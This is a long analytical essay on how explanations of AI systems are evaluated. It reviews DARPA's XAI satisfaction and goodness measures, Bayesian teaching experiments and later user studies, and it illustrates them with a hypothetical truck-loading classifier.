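Most research on self-explanation has involved students, but some experiments have tested people who receive advice from AI. In 2022 Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina had participants make judgments about nutrition. Some participants saw the AI's explanation but not the recommendation it supported, so they had to reach their own conclusion. They made better decisions and learned more than people who saw only the recommendation or who saw both, probably because people who can see the answer have little need to think about the explanation.

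This is good evidence that a finished answer can discourage thought. However, the participants learned about nutrition, not about the AI. Similarly, an analyst who sees an explanation without the label might get better at recognizing loading but still not know how the classifier fails. Hiding the label would also be awkward in DARPA's example, because the system recommends videos based on their labels, so an analyst who knows what she asked for can guess the label of any video it shows her.

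Developers could apply the same idea to the classifier by asking the analyst to predict its label and explain her prediction before she sees the answer. She would then have to think about how the classifier works, and the label would show her when she was wrong, as the textbook did for Chi's students.

### Finding the time

One objection is that busy people don't have time to explore. Prompting nearly doubled the time Chi's students spent on their text. An analyst with 300 videos to review in a day would need 25 hours if she spent five minutes exploring each one. Some users also don't care how a system works and just want to do their job.

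Users don't have to explore every case, though. They could do most of their exploring in training, when missing a video does no harm, and explore again when something surprises them or the developers change the system. The drone operator could do this between missions. Alam's finding that explanations mattered only at critical points suggests that occasional exploration could provide much of the benefit.

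Training has to include false alarms that look right. These don't surprise analysts, so somebody must collect them and show them to analysts. Lack of time is also a weaker objection when mistakes are serious. An hour of training may be well justified if it prevents a single false report of a cargo transfer, but it would be absurd for a program that recommends films.

Hoffman and colleagues propose another way to reduce the effort, which is to let users share what they discover. If one analyst finds that movement between parked trucks causes false alarms, her colleagues do not all have to edit the same video. But they receive her tip as a finished explanation, with the usual risk that they will misunderstand it or apply it too widely. They would probably learn more from it if they also received two or three of her test videos and had to predict the labels.

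## Is a good explanation a good statement or a good effect on the user?

A tip such as "watch for people walking between parked trucks" could help one analyst avoid several false alarms and mean nothing to a colleague who has never used the classifier. Whether it is a good explanation depends on whether one judges its wording or its effect on the reader, and this is the first point on which the accounts differ. On the contrastive account, an explanation is correct if the change it describes would have turned the fact into the foil, regardless of who reads it. On the accounts that start from mental models, sensemaking or self-explanation, an explanation is good if it leads to an improvement in the user.

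### A property of the text or of the situation?

Mueller and colleagues judge an explanation by its effect on the user. They consider any text or image offered as an explanation only a candidate until it has a good effect on a particular person. That effect depends on the material, the situation and its immediate demands, and the person's knowledge, beliefs and goals.

The sentence "no training video showed a checkpoint" is valuable to an analyst who can see a barrier on her screen and is deciding whether to believe the label. It does little for someone who doesn't know that classifiers learn from training videos, or who has five seconds left to decide. The sentence could also come from an inventory of the training data that nobody wrote as an explanation. Mueller and colleagues accept that a plain description can have explanatory value.

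Taken literally, their doctrine means that developers cannot know whether they have built an explanation until somebody has used it. Yet the same review lists eight features that researchers believe good explanations have:

| Feature | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Soundness | The explanation is plausible and consistent with itself |
| Appropriate detail | It has the right amount of detail, in the right places |
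| Veridicality | It does not contradict an ideal model of the system |
| Usefulness | It serves the designer's or user's goal |
| Clarity | People can understand it |
| Completeness | It leaves out little that an ideal model would include |
| Observability | It explains the system's mechanism or process |
| Dimensions of variation | It reveals the conditions under which the system's behavior changes |

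The list and the doctrine are compatible if the listed features are rules of thumb for producing a good effect. Clarity and usefulness depend on the reader, so a developer who checks a draft for them is predicting how users will respond, and that prediction can be wrong.

Completeness and truth are harder to reconcile with the view that an explanation should be judged only by its effect on the user, because Mueller and colleagues accept that a simple or even misleading explanation sometimes works better. On that view, an explanation's truth matters only when it helps the user.

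This is risky, because a false explanation, like the crude rule about barriers, may help only in the cases someone has tried. If developers told analysts that the classifier fails whenever a uniform is visible, analysts would reject the checkpoint videos but also videos of soldiers who really are loading. Checking the statement against the classifier would expose the problem before any analyst missed a shipment.

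### Goodness and satisfaction

The psychology team built a measure for each side of the question. *Metrics for Explainable AI* defines explanation goodness as a judgment of an explanation against listed criteria, made apart from any user's task. Independent judges assess it with a checklist of yes-or-no statements. Explanation satisfaction is how far users feel they understand the system after working with it. Users report it by rating eight statements from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement).

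| Topic | Goodness checklist | Satisfaction scale |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The explanation helps me understand how the tool works | From the explanation, I understand how the tool works |
| Completeness | The explanation is sufficiently complete | The explanation seems complete |
| Use | The explanation helps me know how to use the tool | The explanation tells me how to use the tool |
| Trust | The explanation lets me know how trustworthy the tool is | The explanation lets me judge when to trust the tool and when not to |

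The team acknowledged that the two lists are very similar and said they differ in who answers and when. But the similarity weakens the checklist as a test of a statement, because a judge who answers whether an explanation is satisfying or "helps me understand" is reporting how it affected them. The checklist has no item on whether the explanation is true. One item covers whether it states how accurate the tool is, but an explanation that falsely stated 99% accuracy could pass.

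Hoffman's 2019 slides separate the two ideas more clearly. They list fidelity, completeness, succinctness and dimensions of variation as criteria of goodness, and put "understandable", "satisfying" and "useful" under users' judgments. A checklist based on the first group would come closer to measuring the statement itself.

### From explanation to performance

The team connected its measures in a process model. Initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the task and the AI system. Explanations that are good and satisfying then help the user improve that model, and a good mental model leads to appropriate trust and good performance. Each stage has its own measures:

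| Stage | Measures | For the truck classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Goodness checklist, satisfaction scale | Outside judges read the explanation, and analysts rate it after using it |
| Mental model | Predictions, diagrams, interviews | Analysts predict labels and give their reasons |
| Trust and reliance | Ratings repeated during use | Analysts rate their trust after individual labels and at the end |
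| Performance | Success and speed at the task, quality of the user's predictions | Analysts report real loading and drop false alarms |

The team also proposed a short checklist where users mark why they asked for an explanation, for instance because the AI surprised them. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) kept all these types of measures in the revised version, *Measures for explainable AI*.

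The team described the arrows in its model as hypotheses, and there is evidence against each of them as a general rule. Satisfaction may result from a better mental model rather than help to produce it. Mueller and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a music recommender, in which the improvement in participants' mental models predicted their final satisfaction with its recommendations. People can also perform well without a good mental model. *Metrics for Explainable AI* cites work by Berry and Broadbent in which people could control a simulated industrial process well while misunderstanding it.

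The link to appropriate trust is the most worrying. Dzindolet and colleagues studied people who used an automated aid to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs. People who knew why the aid might make mistakes trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve that trust. An explanation of the checkpoint errors could similarly reassure an analyst that the developers have everything under control.

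The trust scale the team recommended would not detect this. One item reads, "I can count on it to be correct all the time." Full agreement earns the top score, even though it is the wrong answer for a classifier that makes mistakes. To measure whether trust is appropriate, researchers have to compare users' ratings or decisions with the system's reliability in each kind of case.

Another difficulty is that the report uses prediction to measure both the mental model and performance. If researchers use the same predictions for both, the two measures will agree perfectly and the hypothesis connecting them will go untested. For the truck classifier, they could use predictions to measure only the mental model, and measure performance by which videos the analysts report.

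The model also doesn't set thresholds for calling a result good or bad. The team called such thresholds metrics and distinguished them from measures. For example, a 90% success rate might get a carpal tunnel surgeon into trouble but would seem miraculous for a spinal surgeon. The team concluded that "metrics come from policy", so somebody at DARPA or in the analyst's agency would have to decide how many false alarms are tolerable.

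### Testing the satisfaction scale

Litman and the rest of the team began with nine statements. At a DARPA meeting of XAI researchers, 35 people marked each statement as essential for measuring satisfaction, useful but not essential, or not necessary. The team then calculated a content validity ratio, which expresses how far raters agree that an item belongs on a scale. If *p* is the share of raters who marked an item essential or useful, the ratio is

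CVR = 2*p* − 1.

The content validity ratio runs from −1 to +1 and is zero when half of the raters approve. It averaged 0.43 among raters with doctorates and 0.60 among computer scientists, which correspond to approval rates of about 72% and 80%. The report cites 0.50 as the critical value for the average, so the average among raters with doctorates fell short. The team still considered the agreement reasonably high, given the number of raters.

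The test was easier to pass than it appears from these figures. Two of the three answers counted as approval, so raters answering at random would approve two-thirds of the time and produce a ratio of 0.33. The raters were people who build or study XAI systems, so their agreement is weak evidence of what satisfies an intelligence analyst.

Many raters found the statement about irrelevant details confusing, so the team dropped it, leaving eight items in the scale. It was the only statement for which agreement meant dissatisfaction. A participant who agrees with everything out of politeness or boredom now gets the maximum score of 40.

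To find out whether the items go together, the team calculated Cronbach's alpha,

α = [*k* / (*k* − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)],

where *k* is the number of items. Alpha approaches 1 when people who agree strongly with one item also agree strongly with the others. The team reported 0.86, which is good for such a short scale. It also reported an average correlation of 0.71 between items, but eight items with similar variances and that correlation would give an alpha of about 0.95. An alpha of 0.86 implies a correlation nearer 0.43, so one of the printed figures is probably wrong.

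The last test was whether the scale could tell good explanations from bad ones. Eight students and junior researchers at IHMC rated explanations of cruise control, hurricane forecasting and the directions given by cell phones. Experts wrote the good explanations, and the team wrote the bad ones, which were sparse and contained irrelevant details and some errors. For example, in the bad explanation of hurricane forecasting, computers looked up the path that past hurricanes had most often taken from the same starting point.

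Good explanations averaged 42.75 and bad ones 30.00, a difference of about 1.5 standard deviations. With so few raters, the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* < 0.08). The higher average also exceeds the scale's maximum of 40, so the raters may have used the nine-item version, which goes up to 45.

The team concluded that its scale was valid, but the evidence supports only the narrower claim that readers probably give lower ratings to explanations with obvious faults. The team defined satisfaction as a judgment people make after use, yet the reported procedure included no work with the three technologies. It also did not include an explanation that was fluent, detailed and false, the kind most likely to mislead an analyst.

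### Two explanations of one label

The measures can recommend different explanations. Suppose developers draft two explanations of why the checkpoint video got the label "loading":

- **Draft A:** "Inter-vehicle distance is below threshold and the motion feature is active in the inter-vehicle region. Without that activation, the output would be 'parked'."
- **Draft B:** "The trucks are side by side and a worker is moving between them, as you would expect during loading."

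Independent judges who know the classifier's rule score both drafts on the eight features from the 2019 review. Draft A fails only on clarity. Draft B is plausible, clear and suitably detailed, but it fails on the other five features because the classifier cannot recognize workers and the draft does not describe what would change the label.

Analysts then use the system with one draft or the other, fill in the satisfaction scale, and predict the labels of the 20 test videos described earlier. Invented but realistic results might look like this:

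| Measure | Draft A | Draft B | Preferred draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 | A |
| Satisfaction | 20 of 40 | 34 of 40 | B |
| Correct predictions, classifier right | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | Neither |
| Correct predictions, classifier wrong | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | Neither |

Neither group of analysts caught any of the classifier's errors. Those who read draft A did not understand "motion feature" and kept assuming that the classifier was always correct. Those who read draft B concluded that it recognized workers, so they expected it to label the guard's video "parked".

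If a developer had taken the same prediction test after reading draft A, he might have scored 20 out of 20. The same words explain the classifier to one person and not to another, which is the strongest evidence for the review's doctrine. A developer who judged only the statement would install draft A, and it would not help the analysts.

But developers cannot tell from the prediction scores alone what to fix. The two drafts have the same score, although draft A needs plainer words and draft B needs to be true. The goodness ratings show this difference, so they are worth collecting even if the effect on the user is what ultimately matters. A repaired version might read, "Anything that moves between two vehicles standing close together produces the label 'loading', even a guard with empty hands."

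### Many explanations, few participants

Dodge and Burnett (2020), who had been testing explanations on users at Oregon State University, argued in *Position* that researchers had relied too much on satisfaction and should develop better measures of goodness. They used "satisfaction" for any measure taken from people who perform a task with the system, including predictions, so their argument applies to most ways of measuring an effect as well as to questionnaires.

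They objected first that such measures are noisy. In one of their group's experiments, participants with four kinds of explanation predicted an AI agent's next action at 14 decision points. At some points nearly everyone was right, even without an explanation, and at others nearly everyone was wrong, even with one, so these points did not help show which explanation was better. Results also depended on participants' interest and experience, and it was hard to give partial credit for nearly correct predictions.

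Dodge and Burnett also objected that participants saw too little of the agent's behavior, and compared this to looking at a vast expanse through a tiny peephole. Those 14 decisions took up a two-hour session, while the agent had trained for 30,000 episodes. If 2% of a system's explanations are absurd, a participant who sees 14 at random has about a 75% chance of seeing no absurd ones (0.98¹⁴ ≈ 0.75).

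They proposed judging the template that generates the explanations. One of their templates explained predictions about whether offenders would reoffend by counting similar people in the training data. For one person predicted "likely to reoffend", it reported 151 matches, of whom 93 (61%) had reoffended, which gives the prediction some support. For another person with the same prediction, it reported 8 matches, of whom only 2 had reoffended, which contradicts the prediction.

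They ran the template on a whole test set, so they could see how often this happened. It happened because the explanation relied on similar cases while the classifier did not. In a user study, researchers might easily have missed the problem or attributed it to whichever example participants happened to see.

A truck template could work the same way, producing sentences such as "Of the 50 training videos most like this one, 41 show loading." Developers could generate this sentence for 10,000 videos overnight and find every case where the count contradicts the label. They would then know which failures to show analysts, but not whether analysts understand the sentence.

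The argument is convincing about coverage but less so about measurement, as Dodge and Burnett admitted. They imagined changing their template to mention only the matching people who had reoffended. The new version would never contradict the prediction, but it would hide the counter-evidence. They thought most people would consider it worse but had no way to calculate how much worse. A developer who can count contradictions but not measure lost completeness may be tempted to choose the misleading version.

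### Researchers who grade their own work

A second problem with goodness is that the people judging it may be the explanation's own developers, who know what they meant and so are likely to find it clear. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues objected in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction* that when researchers fill in the checklist themselves, their answers may only crudely approximate an explanation's real quality.

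The psychology team wrote that, in a proper experiment, the people who complete the checklist should not be those who created the system. The judges decide whether the developers are right to claim that their explanations are good. But the team also recommended the checklist to developers as a design aid, which invites them to judge their own explanations. Dodge and Burnett likewise described it as a list of questions that researchers and designers ask themselves.

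Using independent judges removes one bias, but the judges may still disagree. An outsider may not know how the classifier works, and so be unable to tell whether draft B is false. XAITK's *Explanation Goodness Checklist*, a page from an online toolkit for explainable AI, repeats the rule about independent judges and notes that data on the checklist's reliability would still be useful. The simplest way to get such data would be to have several judges score the same explanations separately and see how often they agree. Developers can test fidelity without relying on opinion. Wachowiak and colleagues describe a test that measures how often two inputs with the same explanation also receive the same output.

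### The measures in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the satisfaction scale. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) gave participants all eight items, lightly reworded. The scale's reported reliability (alpha) was 0.746 in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025) and 0.91 in *Explainable AI for Well-Being Prediction From Lifestyle Data* (2026). Participants therefore answered the items reasonably consistently, but this doesn't show that the scale measures understanding, because an analyst whom draft B had completely misled would also answer consistently.

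Direct evidence now shows that ratings can miss what matters. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practiced choosing the best ages to claim Social Security, the US public pension. One group received explanations that added useful information, another received "placebic" explanations that sounded explanatory but added nothing, and a third received none. All three groups then took a test without help.

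People who received useful explanations made smaller errors than those who received empty ones (*p* = 0.0025), but the two groups rated their explanations as equally satisfying. People who received useful explanations also earned larger bonuses for accuracy than people who received none, but the difference in average error between these groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.07). The test measured what people had learned about pensions rather than whether they had learned where an AI system fails.

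Even so, this experiment was important because it used plainly deficient explanations as a control. Mueller and colleagues reviewed evaluations of XAI systems in 2019 and found none that had done this. Without such a control, researchers cannot tell whether users like what an explanation contains or only like being given one.

Ratings may also fail to separate the stages of the team's process model. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), 166 online shoppers compared two kinds of explanation for why a program had judged a product review to be real or fake. They rated satisfaction, trust, understandability and three other qualities. Each set of ratings was reliable, but the researchers could not statistically separate many of the sets from one another. They compared the correlations between items on different scales with the correlations between items on the same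 scale. A ratio near 1 suggests that two scales measure the same thing, and many ratios exceeded the usual limits of 0.85 to 0.90.

If satisfaction and trust are one general feeling, a correlation between them cannot support the hypothesis that one leads to the other. But the study's format may have exaggerated the overlap. Participants rated which of two explanations was better on each quality, and someone with a clear favorite could choose it on every quality.

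The researchers in that study also went unusually far in emphasizing an explanation's effect on the user. They had a language model write one kind of explanation from the cues that shoppers said they used themselves, and did not intend these explanations to reproduce the program's internal logic. They argued that faithfulness to the program is neither necessary nor sufficient for helping people make sense of a result. This approach may be acceptable for a shopper who only wants help with a review. For the truck analyst, it would produce something like draft B, because the cues she uses herself include uniforms and cargo.

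*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that people were more satisfied, across 30 scenarios, with explanations they considered feasible, consistent, complete and trustworthy, and about as complex as they wanted. People's opinion of the answer may also affect their satisfaction. An analyst who already agrees with the label "loading", for example, may like draft B for that reason alone. The well-being study allowed for this by including the size of the program's error in its analysis.

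Researchers have also developed more specialized questionnaires. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) addresses whether users understand the input features an explanation mentions, which is where draft A failed. *Development and validation of the TechTra Scales* (Hein, Ullrich and Diefenbach, 2026) presents scales for measuring how transparent people find a technology and how much transparency they need.

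Validation can also be stricter than it was in 2018, when the DARPA team kept any item that more than half of its raters approved, which is equivalent to a content validity ratio above zero. *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), which adapted an existing ten-item scale, required a ratio of at least 0.49 for each item and dropped one. But none of these improvements to questionnaires can show that high scores go with good decisions.

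### An experiment to decide between the measures

Researchers would need to compare many explanations to find out which measure predicts good use, since two or three could differ in too many ways. They could prepare 40, covering several classifiers. Some would be true and clear, some true but hard to read like draft A, some fluent but false like draft B, and some empty. Independent judges would score them for goodness.

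Three separate groups of analysts would then work with the explanations. One would rate satisfaction, another would predict labels, and the third would only decide which new videos to report. The groups have to be separate because asking people to predict or explain can improve their understanding. Like the prediction scores, the score for good use would be an average, in this case of the share of correct labels that analysts accept and the share of false alarms that they reject.

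The researchers could then calculate how well each measure predicts good use across the 40 explanations. If the correlation were 0.5, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.22 to 0.70. With only 12 explanations, the interval would run from about −0.10 to 0.83, which includes zero.

Assigning twenty analysts to each explanation in each group would require 2,400 people, or 600 if each person worked with four explanations from different classifiers. Most of the studies Mueller and colleagues reviewed had fewer than 100 participants. The researchers could start with a cheaper task and ordinary volunteers, then repeat the most important comparisons with analysts.

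They should also repeat the experiment with people who know how classifiers work. If the same explanations worked best for both groups, developers could rely mainly on judging the statement. If draft A led developers to good decisions and analysts to bad ones, no single goodness score could predict its value to both groups, and each new group of users would need its own test.

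## The computational model that was planned and not delivered

Testing 40 explanations on as many as 2,400 people would be expensive, and each new group of users might need its own test. DARPA hoped a computer program could predict the results instead. The accounts of explanation also disagree about whether anyone can write such a program. For the psychology team, the value of an explanation depended on the learner's knowledge and goals and on the situation, all of which are hard to quantify. One of the technical teams, at Rutgers University, already had an equation for choosing explanations when it joined DARPA's program.

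### What the model had to predict

DARPA left the design to the bidders, who had to describe how they would model each element of a theory and which predictions they could test. Any such model would need at least three inputs, namely the explanation, the case it concerns, and a description of the user's prior beliefs and goals. It would predict a measurable outcome, such as the user's satisfaction, ability to anticipate what the system will do, or success at the task.

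For the truck classifier, the inputs might be the checkpoint video, a draft explanation, and an analyst's belief that the classifier recognizes cargo. The output might be a 60% chance that the analyst rejects the label "loading".

The yearly test was to compare such forecasts with the technical teams' results. Suppose each of the eleven teams compared two versions of its explanations, and the model correctly predicted the better version for eight teams. Random guessing would do at least that well about 11% of the time. Luck would become an unlikely explanation only with nine or more correct predictions, which random guessing would produce about 3% of the time.

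The test also became harder to run. Gunning and colleagues report that the program dropped its plan to evaluate everyone on the same problems because a variety of problems seemed more valuable. The model would therefore have had to forecast results for tasks as different as answering questions about photographs and following a strategy game, with no common scale for comparing the results.

### A roster of hypotheses

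The psychology team had doubts from the start about the research the model would draw on. Its review had found no comprehensive theory to program, only hypotheses that psychologists had tested mostly on students and schoolchildren. Many of these hypotheses came from philosophy and computer science.

Mueller and colleagues sorted the hypotheses into seven categories. The last column below suggests what a programmer would still have to find out:

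| Category | Example | What a program would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Types of explanation | An explanation can concern a cause, a purpose or the features of a category | Which type this user wants |
| Links to other reasoning | Explaining why something is so also involves predicting what might happen next | Which prediction she will make |
| Links to learning | Explanations draw on prior knowledge to form mental models | What she already knows |
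| Uses | Explanations change beliefs only if they let people build an alternative mental model | Whether she can build one |
| Features of good explanations | Mentioning several alternative causes makes an explanation less convincing | How much each extra cause matters |
| Limits and biases | People often confuse a plausible explanation with one that has evidence behind it | How far plausibility makes up for weak evidence |
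| Individual differences | Some people accept superficial explanations, while others reflect more | Which kind of person she is |

Most of these hypotheses give the direction of an effect but not its size. Suppose one draft explanation of the checkpoint label cites only the guard's movement, while another traces a chain from the guard to the motion feature to the label. According to the roster, people prefer explanations that cite a single cause, but they also like several causes that form a simple chain. A program can't choose between the drafts without a weight for each preference.

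Such vagueness may also explain why the hypotheses rarely conflict with one another.

The reliance on students is a less serious obstacle. A model based on students could still produce numbers, though they might be wrong for intelligence analysts. Comparing them with analysts' results would reveal any errors, and the team could then correct the model.

### "A bridge too far"

DARPA's 2016 schedule called for a "computational model of explanation". In the version that Gunning and Aha published in summer 2019, the same row of the chart has a "theoretical model", meant to support system development and evaluation. The change had therefore happened by about the time the computational model was due.

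In their 2021 retrospective, Gunning and colleagues wrote that developing computational models had proved "a bridge too far". They credited the psychology team with producing descriptive models instead, which they considered critical to designing good user studies. A descriptive model sets out the stages of a process, such as how an explanation affects a user's mental model, which in turn affects the user's performance. An experimenter can use it to decide what to measure, but not to calculate how many checkpoint videos an analyst will reject.

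The retrospective does not explain why the model was not delivered. For the model DARPA requested, a plausible reason is that psychology had no theory to base it on. A program that covers eleven different AI systems needs something close to a general theory.

But a program that predicts one kind of response to one kind of explanation needs much less. Lack of skill is also an unlikely reason, since Mueller had a background in computational modeling. The team's view of explanation may have contributed, because it made the list of inputs very long. The best test of this inference is what the Rutgers team managed to compute.

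### Bayesian teaching

The Rutgers team, led by Patrick Shafto, treated explaining an AI system as a form of teaching. Bayesian teaching is a theory of how a teacher should choose examples for a learner who updates her beliefs by the rules of probability. The teacher picks each example in proportion to how strongly it leads the learner to the intended belief. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, give the general formula:

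P_T(*x* | Θ) = P_L(Θ | *x*) P(*x*) / Σ P_L(Θ | *x′*) P(*x′*)

Here Θ is the belief the teacher wants the learner to reach, and *x* is a possible explanation. P_L(Θ | *x*) is the probability the learner gives to that belief after seeing *x*. P(*x*) is any preference the teacher has in advance, such as a preference for short explanations, and the sum covers all possible explanations.

Suppose the analyst thinks it equally likely that the truck classifier recognizes cargo or that it reacts to movement between trucks that are close together. The second hypothesis is true, so the teacher wants her to believe it. The teacher can show her one of three videos, all of which the classifier labeled "loading", and starts with no preference among them.

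| Video | Chance of "loading" if it recognizes cargo | Chance of "loading" if it reacts to movement | Her belief in movement afterwards | Chance the teacher picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crew carries crates between the trucks | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 25% |
| A man carries what may be a small box | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 30% |
| A guard walks by with empty hands | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 45% |

For the guard's video, her new belief is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9. The three beliefs add up to 2.0, so the teacher picks this video with probability 0.9 / 2.0, or 45%. The crew's video leaves her belief at 0.5, because both hypotheses predict its label equally well.

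Most existing methods do the equivalent of a teacher showing the best video every time. Yang and colleagues point out that this is risky when the teacher's model of the learner may be wrong, because the teacher will then keep making the same poor choice.

P_L is closest to what DARPA had ordered, because it forecasts the effect of an explanation on a user. Suppose the analyst starts 90% sure that the classifier recognizes cargo. The guard's video then raises her belief that it recognizes movement from 10% to only 50%, and a second, similar video from another checkpoint raises it to 90%. Before recruiting anyone, the developers would learn that one example is not enough. But they would need realistic numbers for the table, and the ones above are invented.

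### Barns, flagpoles and X-rays

For their main experiment, the Rutgers researchers got the numbers from a neural network that stood in for the learner. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked 631 people to guess which of two labels an image classifier had given to each of 150 photographs. The classifier was right about 50 of the photographs and wrong about 100. For example, it had labeled a photograph of a barn "flagpole".

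There were 15 conditions. Participants saw real category names or only "Category A" and "Category B", with or without saliency maps, and with or without four example images. Some sets of examples were ones that the stand-in learner would find helpful, and others varied from helpful to misleading. The table compares participants who saw category names, helpful examples and maps with participants who saw only the photograph and the names:

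| Correct guesses | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| All photographs | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would classify things as they did, a tendency the researchers call belief projection. Explanations made people more likely to expect a mistake, including when the classifier was correct.

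The overall gain depends on how often the classifier was wrong, which was two-thirds of the time. If it were wrong only 5% of the time and people guessed as they did here, those with explanations would be right about 77% of the time and those without about 83%. Explanations would raise the overall score only if the classifier were wrong more than about 36% of the time. They could still be worth having where missing an error does much more harm than doubting a correct answer.

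Another result matters more for the dispute about prediction. The researchers checked whether the helpfulness they had calculated for each set of examples predicted how well the 419 participants who saw examples would do. It did when the classifier was right, but when the classifier was wrong they found no relationship after allowing for its accuracy on that category. The improvement in spotting mistakes came from the saliency maps. Yang and colleagues' description of their method as well calibrated to human users is too generous, because the forecasts failed for cases like the checkpoint video.

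The problem may lie in the stand-in learner, which compared the photograph with the four examples and started with no preference for either label. The experiment showed that a person who sees a barn starts with a strong belief that the classifier will call it a barn, and the calculation left this tendency out.

In a separate study, people slightly preferred the helpful examples to random ones and strongly preferred them to misleading ones. Users can apparently recognize a bad set of examples more easily than a good one.

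The team also tried its method on people closer to DARPA's expert users. For *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021), Folke, Yang and colleagues recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student. A neural network had examined chest X-rays for pneumothorax, in which air escapes into the space around a lung. For each of eight X-rays, the participants first made their own diagnosis. They then studied four examples with saliency maps, saw the map for the X-ray they had diagnosed, and predicted what the network had concluded.

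Participants were right about six of the eight X-rays on average, and none was right about fewer than five. The network misdiagnosed half of the X-rays, so someone who diagnosed every X-ray correctly and assumed the network did too would have scored four. In later trials, participants were more willing to certify the network for images like the one they were viewing when it had diagnosed that image correctly.

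These scores are good, but it is hard to credit them to the examples, because nobody did the prediction task without explanations. The maps also showed the network's own estimate of the probability of pneumothorax at each pixel, so a large bright patch nearly revealed the answer.

### Predicting the effect of a saliency map

The Rutgers team corrected the main weakness of its stand-in learner in a later theory. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) agreed with the psychology team that no precise theory existed of how people interpret AI explanations. With DARPA funding, they built one from Bayes' rule, a 1998 measure of similarity, and the psychologist Roger Shepard's 1987 law, which describes how readily people extend what they know about one thing to another that resembles it.

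According to the theory, people first assume that the AI will choose the label they would choose. When they see a saliency map, they compare it with the regions they would have marked to justify each label. The better the match, the more they believe that the AI chose that label:

P(label | map) ∝ P(label) × exp[−λ(1 − *s*)]

P(label) is the person's belief before she sees the map, and *s* is the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the map and the one she would have drawn for that label. The number λ sets how quickly belief falls as the similarity decreases.

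Suppose the analyst sees the checkpoint video without its label and thinks there is a 20% chance that the classifier said "loading" and an 80% chance that it said "parked". A first draft of the map highlights the guard, and has a similarity of 0.7 to what she would draw for "loading" and 0.3 to what she would draw for "parked". If λ is 5, her belief that the classifier said "loading" rises to 65%. A blurrier draft, with similarities of 0.5 and 0.4, raises it to only 29%. The developers would make the kind of comparison DARPA had wanted and choose the first draft, because she would be better prepared for the mistake.

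To test the theory, the researchers used 89 photographs, of which the classifier had mislabeled 59. They asked 41 people to guess the classifier's label without a map and 46 to guess it with one. Another 137 people marked the regions they considered important for one label or the other. The researchers fitted only one number, λ. Predicted and actual success at guessing the label correlated at 0.86 across the photographs. The maps made people's guesses worse for 33 of the photographs, and the model captured such declines as well as the improvements.

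Part of that correlation comes from the starting beliefs, which the researchers took from people who had seen the same photographs. But the full model predicted answers better than the starting beliefs alone (*p* = 0.006), so comparing the maps improved the predictions.

A more practical objection is that the researchers needed data from 178 people to predict the answers of 46. Developers could reuse those data to compare many kinds of map for the same images, but new images would require new drawings. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how widely the model can be used until a program can generate the drawings.

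The theory shows that researchers could build a useful model of a narrow problem without a comprehensive theory, using ideas that were available before the program began. But it covered only one kind of explanation and only choices between two labels for ordinary photographs, so it gives no reason to think that the psychology team could have delivered a model for all eleven systems.

### What the equation leaves out

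Yang and colleagues describe the human learner in Bayesian teaching as "a passive recipient". The teacher decides what the learner should come to believe and selects the material. The learner does not ask questions, say what surprised her, or look for cases of her own, although on the naturalistic account these activities make up most of explaining.

The learner also chooses from a fixed list of hypotheses, which had two entries in the worked case. If she believes something not on the list, such as that the classifier recognizes uniforms, the guard's video will seem to confirm her belief, while the equation still puts her confidence in movement at 90%. Peirce's account of abduction includes a step for generating hypotheses, but Bayesian teaching does not, so the teacher would have to ask the learner what she thinks or guess.

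Mueller and colleagues also hold that the explainer and the learner each need some idea of how the other is thinking. In Bayesian teaching, the teacher has a model of the learner, but the learner has no model of the teacher. A human learner, however, may well wonder why someone is showing her a guard with empty hands, and work out the point from that.

Some of these gaps look easier to fill than others. The Rutgers researchers suggest extending the equation to users who ask questions, by calculating how much each answer would reduce their uncertainty. They also recommend separate learner models for different groups, such as engineers and clinicians. Gunning and Aha report that the team was developing interactive explanations that guided users as they explored a large collection of texts. Listing in advance every hypothesis an analyst might invent is much harder.

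The equation's narrowness also has the advantage of making it easier to test. The equation gave a definite prediction about the barn and the flagpole, and the experiment showed where it was wrong. A similar experiment could hardly have contradicted the Data/Frame model.

### Simulated users in 2026

More recently, researchers have combined the two approaches by observing how people reason and then programming those strategies into a model. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, had 24 students think aloud while they used explanations of an AI system that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes. Some explanations were decision trees, which lead through a series of if-then rules. Others gave a weight for each attribute, to be multiplied by the attribute's value and added to the rest. The researchers identified seven reasoning strategies and programmed a simulated user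 that picks the strategy with the best balance of accuracy and speed.

They compared the simulated user with 340 people who made 27,600 decisions. Participants either predicted the AI's label or changed one attribute to get a different label. Weights helped most with the wines, where each attribute had a fairly steady effect, and rules helped most with the mushrooms, where the pattern was less regular. People found rules harder to apply from memory than weights, and changing a label was harder than predicting one. The simulated user reproduced most of these results and fitted people's decisions better than standard machine-learning models did.

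If the mushroom result carries over, rules would suit the truck classifier better than weights. Movement matters only when the trucks are close together, and a single weight for movement can't represent that.

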